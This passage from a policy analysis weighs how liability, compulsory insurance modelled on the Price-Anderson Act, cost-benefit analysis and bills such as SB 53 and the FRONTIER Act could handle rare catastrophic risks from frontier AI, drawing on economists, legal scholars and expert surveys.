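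A more practical objection is that companies would hide small accidents. A company facing $4.9 billion in total damages could offer the victims $300 million, three times their loss, to settle in secret. Both sides would be better off, but the regulator would miss the precursor it most needed to know about. A legislature could halve the punitive award for companies that report promptly, to $2.4 billion in this example. But if officials discovered only one hidden accident in three, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $7.2 billion to make reporting cheaper, and SB 53's maximum is $1 million.

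Punitive damages also require a plaintiff, so a court can't impose them on a developer whose model helped with an attack that police stopped before anybody was hurt.

### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Compulsory insurance makes more money available for victims and gives the insurer a financial interest in the developer's safety. If the law required the $20 billion company to hold $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the $100 million upgrade, which lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, would cut the insurer's expected payments by $100 million a year. An insurer that had checked the upgrade could lower the premium by about that much, so the upgrade would pay for itself within a year. Without an inspection, the insurer would have no basis for the discount, and the company might take even less care because the insurer would pay for the damage.

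No private insurer could offer $100 billion of cover for one company. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power and dealt with it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. For large commercial reactors, the scheme now has these layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Every reactor owner, after an accident anywhere | About $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total, plus a surcharge of up to 5% |
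| Beyond the pool | Nobody automatically; Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

Owners of US nuclear reactors pay into a shared pool only after an accident has used up the site's insurance. With about 95 reactors in the pool, roughly $16 billion is available for one accident, though owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. Each owner has a reason to care about its rivals' safety because it would help pay for their accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies set up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants.

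The act also caps liability at the total of the first two layers. Kierans and colleagues point out that this helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at over 20 trillion yen, well above $100 billion, and an American accident on that scale would cost several times what the pool could pay.

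An AI version of the Price-Anderson pool would have far fewer contributors. If six developers had to supply the same $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion after a rival's catastrophe. Large developers might be able to pay that, but the pool would cover only 3% of a $500 billion loss. The government would have to cover most of the rest, and taxpayers would subsidize the riskiest companies unless it charged developers for this coverage in advance. A fee based on test results would keep some of the incentive to reduce risk that private premiums provide. Legislators would also have to decide whether to cover attacks by foreign states, since Price-Anderson excludes acts of war.

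Insurers object that they have no past losses from which to calculate a premium. If an estimate of the probability could be wrong by a factor of ten, so could the premium, and an insurer will charge for the worst case or refuse to sell. Nuclear insurers had the same difficulty in 1957, when commercial nuclear power had hardly begun, but they limited how much they would insure instead of refusing to sell. They pooled their money and offered $60 million per reactor, and the government agreed to cover the next $500 million.

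In 2026 many insurers are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Since January, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, has offered American insurers general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply them at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that caused thousands of losses at once.

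Some insurers sell specialized cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and policies available through Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors. These failures happen often enough for insurers to test for them and estimate a price, which isn't true of a biological attack. Frontier developers can buy only modest amounts of cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. A payout of $300 million would cover 0.06% of a $500 billion loss.

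A law that required much more cover than insurers were willing to sell would in effect ban frontier development until insurers chose to sell it. Legislators could avoid this by first requiring an amount that developers can already buy, such as $200 million, and raising it each year as incident reports and test results helped insurers set prices. Until private cover grew much larger, the public would still carry most of the risk, so legislators would have to rely mainly on duties that apply before any harm occurs.

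## How much weight rare, severe risks should carry

Duties that apply before any harm occurs cost money even if no catastrophe would have happened, and enforcing them takes time that officials could spend on ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software. Legislators therefore need a way to compare rare, severe risks with ordinary ones, and the usual method is cost-benefit analysis.

### Two risks with the same expected cost

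In a hypothetical state, AI systems cause 200,000 ordinary harms a year, such as wrongly refused loans, at an average cost of $5,000 each, or $1 billion in total. The state also faces a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, which has the same expected annual cost. A rule that cuts either risk by 10% would save an expected $100 million a year, so it would be worth having at a cost of $50 million a year.

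If the chance of catastrophe is really 0.1%, the catastrophe rule saves only $10 million, and the state loses $40 million a year by adopting it. The rule on ordinary harms is much less prone to this kind of error because auditors can count those harms.

The share of the risk that a rule removes matters as much as the probability, because the saving depends on their product:

saving = yearly chance × share of the risk removed × loss

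| Yearly chance of a $100 billion loss | Rule removes 1% of the risk | Rule removes 10% | Rule removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| 0.5% | $5 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $100 million | $500 million |

A $50 million rule against a $100 billion catastrophe breaks even at a 0.1% chance of the catastrophe if it removes half of the risk. At a 1% chance, the rule costs more than it saves if it removes only a hundredth of the risk. Lawmakers also can't decide where to spend the next $50 million from the total size of a risk alone, because the benefit of a new rule depends on what existing rules already prevent. A state that already regulates hiring software might find that a second rule removes only another 2% of ordinary harms, which saves $20 million, while the first safeguards against a catastrophe are still cheap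 and effective. A few years later, another rule on ordinary harms could be the better use of the money.

Legislators who don't know the probability can calculate how high it would have to be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs. The rule that removes 10% of the risk breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.5%, so they only have to judge whether the true figure is higher or lower. The White House's Circular A-4, which guides federal agencies on cost-benefit analysis, recommends this break-even calculation when an agency can't quantify a benefit, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism.

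Better information also has value. Suppose legislators think the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The rule would then save $55 million on average, $5 million more than it costs. If they could learn the true chance first, they would adopt the rule only in the 1% case, for a net gain of $50 million half the time, or $25 million on average. Perfect information would therefore be worth the difference, $20 million a year. Incident reports and tests can't provide perfect information, but a cheap reporting duty could be worth its cost even if it never directly prevented an attack.

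### Reasons to give catastrophes extra weight

The calculation treats one loss of $100 billion as equal to 20 million losses of $5,000. Economists have a standard reason to doubt this, which is that an extra dollar matters more to people who have little left. Under a common assumption, someone whose consumption falls by half values an extra dollar four times as much. If a disaster destroys a share *f* of everything a society consumes, each lost dollar then counts on average this many times as much as a dollar lost in normal times:

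1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of America's yearly output, so it would get only about 0.3% extra weight. Losing half of all consumption would count twice as much, and losing 90% would count ten times as much. By this reasoning, a disaster just above SB 53's $1 billion threshold deserves almost no extra weight if insurance or the government spreads the loss, while a disaster that threatens a whole society deserves a great deal.

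The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the weight given to rare, severe risks can grow without limit, a result he called a "dismal theorem". The theorem assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that nothing guarantees people a minimum to live on. It also assumes that people must use limited evidence to estimate how widely outcomes can vary. A few observations can't rule out a much wider range than they suggest, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

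A disaster that leaves people with a tenth of their consumption makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much to them, and one that leaves them with a hundredth makes it worth 10,000 times as much. Even if the second disaster is 50 times less likely than the first, it adds twice as much to the expected value of having an extra dollar afterwards. A disaster that leaves a thousandth, and is 50 times less likely again, adds twice as much as the second. If the pattern continues, the sum never stops growing. Taken literally, this implies that a society should sacrifice almost anything today to have slightly more after the worst disasters. Weitzman thought there must be some limit, such as a finite value on survival, but that the answer would depend heavily on where economists set it.

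Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), showed that it can pay to postpone a decision nobody can undo, even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Publishing a model's weights is such a decision. Suppose publication would bring $2 billion in benefits, $200 million of it in the first year, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause $30 billion of damage. Publishing now has an expected gain of $500 million:

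$2 billion − (5% × $30 billion) = $0.5 billion

If the developer instead tests the model for a year and publishes it only if it is safe, it gives up the first year's benefits and gains $1.71 billion on average (95% × $1.8 billion). Even tests that missed half of the dangerous models would leave a gain of about $1 billion. But delay, like an attack, can do irreversible harm, since patients could die because a useful medical tool arrived a year late.

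Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a more general rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He argued that when the worst case is catastrophic, regulators should take special precautions even if they can't reliably estimate its probability. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only much later, and acting under an unknown probability is different from acting under a known one.

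Sunstein's first two grounds are corrections for mistakes, so a legislature that used the right expected value and acted on time would have no reason to add weight because of them. Only the third could justify spending more than the expected loss. Sunstein had also criticized broader precautionary principles because regulation creates its own risks, and his version requires regulators to consider what each precaution costs.

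### Limits on precaution

The economist William Nordhaus replied to Weitzman in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The expected loss is finite if probability falls fast enough as outcomes become more extreme, or if there is a limit to how much those outcomes matter. He also stressed that a society may learn about a danger and act before the worst happens. This is more reassuring for global warming, which takes decades, than for a pathogen that spreads within weeks.

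A simple list of losses shows how much the conditions matter. If there is a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, and each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely, then every loss adds $1 billion to the expected loss, however long the list. If the list ends at $100 trillion, slightly less than a year of world output, it has four losses and the total is $4 billion. If each tenfold larger loss is instead 100 times less likely, the total is only about $1.1 billion. Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but nobody has the data to show which of these patterns AI misuse follows.

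Giving extra weight to severity also creates a problem, because anyone can describe a worse disaster than the last one. One campaigner might claim that a chess program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending civilization, and another might claim that restricting AI will prevent the discovery of a drug that would stop the next pandemic. A legislature that considered only severity would have to both restrict AI and subsidize it.

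Legislators can avoid this by asking for some evidence that a disaster could happen, such as a known mechanism or a worrying test result, before giving it special weight. Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks would qualify, since developers already test models for both, but the chess program would not.

### Whether a law can rest on an unreliable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the probabilities are too unreliable to support any argument of this kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. Car insurers use records of past accidents, but no past event resembles human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and the laws of physics, but there is no such theory for AI. Forecasters must therefore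 rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

A good track record can't show whose judgement of rare risks to trust, because ordinary forecasts barely test skill at predicting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

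They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to give people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, especially if the restrictions would burden some, such as companies that depend on open models, much more than others. They compare acting on a tiny chance of an enormous loss to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible.

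Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answers them in the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and that much of existing law would be invalid if laws could not rest on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He also thinks AI has relevant precedents, including earlier jumps in ability, systems that pursued the wrong goal, and species driven to extinction by more capable ones. Forecasters can study these to estimate the probability of each step toward catastrophe, then multiply the probabilities.

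Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. The largest survey of AI researchers at the time, Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found that between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least that chance, depending on how the question was worded. Precedents for each step also don't establish how likely all the steps are to happen together. Risk assessments of escaping agents have the same problem.

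Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Strictly applied, this strategy would mean rejecting the $50 million rule. Without the rule, the worst case is a loss of $100 billion. With it, the catastrophe is less likely but still possible, so the worst case is the same loss plus the $50 million spent on the rule. Maximin supports only measures that eliminate the worst outcome or make it less severe, such as a ban or a stockpile of vaccines. The case for most safety duties is that they make a catastrophe less likely, so their supporters have to consider probability.

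The dispute is also mostly about extinction, while the statutes start at 51 deaths or serious injuries. Police and insurers have long records of cyberattacks and terrorism, so there are better precedents for harms at the lower end of the statutory range than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against a burdensome restriction whose only possible justification is a tiny chance of extinction. It is much weaker against a duty to report stolen model weights, which would be useful at almost any plausible probability.

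The two sides are closer on the need for better information than their essays suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, argues that evidence for a law should include modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as harms that have already occurred. It also recommends policies that generate more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) likewise calls for making reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy.

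### What experts estimate

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

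For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 21% if governments and companies took no further measures, and 12% if they took pragmatic ones. Spread evenly over five years, 21% is about 4.6% a year. That is nine times the 0.5% at which the $50 million rule breaks even, so legislators who accepted the estimate would have little reason to dispute the rule.

There are good reasons not to take the survey result at face value. The category includes autonomous weapons that governments build for themselves, which no frontier statute covers. The survey also didn't require a single incident to cause all the damage. Cybercrime may already cost $500 billion a year, the starting estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, so AI could add $100 billion over five years through millions of small frauds. A panelist who counted those frauds would be estimating a different risk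 from the one SB 53 defines.

The method may also have inflated the figures. People who divide points among five boxes tend to put some in every box, and the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with the pragmatic measures in place. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They mention tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those were for disasters that kill about 800 million people, so the gap partly reflects different definitions.

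The panel's rankings may be more useful than its percentages. When asked which three risks worried them most, 27% of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. But concentration of power, false information and unemployment each ranked high on at least one measure, so the panel did not divide AI risks neatly into ordinary harms and catastrophes.

The fall from 21% to 12% doesn't show that safety laws work. Saeri and colleagues assumed that "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures exist, but did not ask which measures would be effective or what they would cost. They gave no further description of the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

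A smaller study for the research organization RAND comes closer to that question. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts were not very optimistic about any of them, and they became more doubtful over three rounds. They thought the most promising measures were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last.

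The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois statute both require audits, which the experts rated low. But the experts judged whether a measure was feasible as well as whether it was desirable, so a low rating doesn't mean they thought audits would fail to reduce risk. They also answered in January and February 2025, before any state had a frontier statute, and Illinois has since shown that a legislature can pass an audit requirement. Their doubts about comprehensive federal action have proved more accurate so far. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that legislators start with programs for disclosing flaws and with safe harbors, which protect researchers from legal action when they look for flaws. These measures cost little, so they could be worthwhile even if they removed only a small part of the risk.

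### Putting a price on disasters that have not happened

Insurers already estimate losses from attacks that nobody has attempted. For the federal terrorism insurance program, the government sent them a scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive cesium. It specified the explosive's weight, the wind direction and the neighborhoods downwind, and insurers had to calculate their likely losses.

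*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for frontier AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the probability and cost of each one, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would then repeat the exercise to identify dangers they had not yet imagined.

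Their starting point is a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss *X* by time *t* is the sum of the individual losses *Z*, where *N(t)* is the number of disasters so far:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the simplest version, the expected total loss is the average number of disasters multiplied by the average loss from each. To estimate either number, an analyst needs some idea of what could go wrong. Drug regulators usually have one. They may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the risks of AI are harder to estimate because analysts can't list all the relevant events.

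Three invented scenarios show what the process would add.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware stops a national payment system for a week | 0.5% | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Attackers corrupt the records of several hospital groups | 0.2% | $5 billion | $10 million |
| A small group releases an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | $2 trillion | $200 million |

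The scenarios give an estimated loss of $310 million a year. An estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would be zero, because there have been none. Each probability is a judgement, and the total leaves out whatever the writers failed to imagine, but an outsider can see which assumption to dispute. If a biologist shows that the third scenario's probability is ten times too high, the total falls to $130 million.

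Detailed stories can also make events seem more likely than they are. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them. An underwriter who reads ten pages about a stolen pathogen could make the same mistake. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the scenario writers and the underwriters independent, which should help, because an underwriter has no stake in somebody else's story. A legislature could also test the process cheaply by giving two groups of underwriters the same scenarios and comparing their answers.

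### Whether catastrophe warnings distract from present harms

Some critics object to the whole exercise because they think talk of catastrophe takes attention from people AI is already harming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) puts the objection in terms of global inequality. One of its authors had argued that rich parties in the global North focus on existential risk, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The article accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but questions whether they should come first, and for whom. It also cites a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. The committee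 counted cyberattacks among these, and the frontier statutes also cover them.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers the *Nature* editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the two are connected because the harms AI does now can make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. For instance, false medical information is an ordinary harm in a normal year, but during an epidemic it could persuade people to refuse a vaccine.

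Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

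This is good evidence about how individuals react to headlines, but weaker evidence about legislatures, because a reader can worry about two risks at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, similarly notes that the experiments leave open whether catastrophe stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

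American states enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, and only two, in California and New York, were general statutes on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Most of the rest dealt with more immediate problems, so concern about catastrophe can't have kept those problems off the agenda altogether. This is only a rough indication, because the count leaves out the hours legislators spent on each law and the bills that failed because nobody had time for them.

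Catastrophe warnings may even be a poor way to get attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Its authors tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for advocacy, campaign and policy organizations, so they know the problem firsthand but also have an interest in which messages succeed.

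Competition for money is easier to deal with than competition for attention. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees, but only enough to run the mandatory register of developers. The U.S. House text sets no fee for reviewing incident reports or preparing emergency orders, so Congress would have to find that money elsewhere, possibly from agencies that handle fraud or discrimination. A broader fee would let developers pay for this work, since their models make it necessary.

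### The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test

The FRONTIER Act would make weighing benefits against risks a legal duty for a few companies. An outside verifier would have to judge whether a "very large" developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill leaves the method to the verifier, who must describe it in a plan when applying for a license, and to later Commerce Department rules.

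Suppose a model has expected benefits of $30 billion a year and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model easily passes the bill's test, which compares total benefits with total losses. Now suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk, preventing $500 million of expected damage. The developer should buy it, but the test doesn't require it because the model passes without it. Comparing totals only shows whether the model is better than no model. It would be more useful to test whether the next safeguard is worth its price.

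The comparison also includes benefits from every use of the model, including homework and office letters, but only catastrophic harms. If criminals used the model to commit $5 billion of small frauds, a verifier could leave them out. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count the model's total benefits or only its improvement over earlier models. If customers could get most of the same benefits from last year's model, the new one adds much less than $30 billion.

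Deaths make the result even more sensitive to the probability. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million a life, an epidemic that killed a million people would cost $13.7 trillion. If the model's yearly benefits are $10 billion, they outweigh that risk only when the chance is below about 0.07% a year:

$10 billion ÷ $13.7 trillion = 0.07%

A verifier would have to decide which side of that line the model falls on, even though experts' estimates of such risks can differ by a factor of 50. So two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

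The Food and Drug Administration makes a similar comparison when it approves a medicine because its benefits outweigh its known risks. It can do this because companies have usually given the drug to hundreds or thousands of patients and compared them with patients who didn't take it. No verifier will have such data on biological attacks. The department also can't easily check a verifier's work afterwards, since years without an attack are very weak evidence that the verifier judged the risk correctly. One catastrophe wouldn't prove that a judgement was unreasonable either, because an event with a 0.05% chance sometimes happens.

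The bill's emergency power lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model based only on imminent catastrophic risk, without weighing its benefits. A verifier could therefore find the $30 billion model acceptable one week, and the Secretary could suspend it the next on the same evidence. Officials may well need a simpler test when they have to act quickly. But if a suspension lasts for months, it can do significant harm to hospitals and businesses that depend on the model, and the Secretary should have to consider that harm before renewing the order.

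The department could make the verifier's test more workable by issuing rules that set a standard value for a life, list scenarios every verifier must assess, and require verifiers to state how far the probability would have to rise before the model failed. A model that would still pass if its risk were 100 times the best estimate would need little further argument, while one that would fail if the estimate doubled would need more safeguards or a second opinion.

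British safety law offers a different model, which gives severe risks extra but not unlimited weight. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance at one industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Below that level, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and can refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the operator would have to buy a $50 million safeguard that prevented $20 million of expected damage.

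For AI, the limit of 1 in 5,000 would raise the same dispute over probabilities as the FRONTIER Act's test. The duty to keep adding safeguards would be easier to apply, because testers can measure how often a filter stops them from getting help with a weapon, and the developer knows what the filter costs. A verifier would still need a rough probability to judge an expensive safeguard, but could require cheap ones without settling whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1% or 0.1%.
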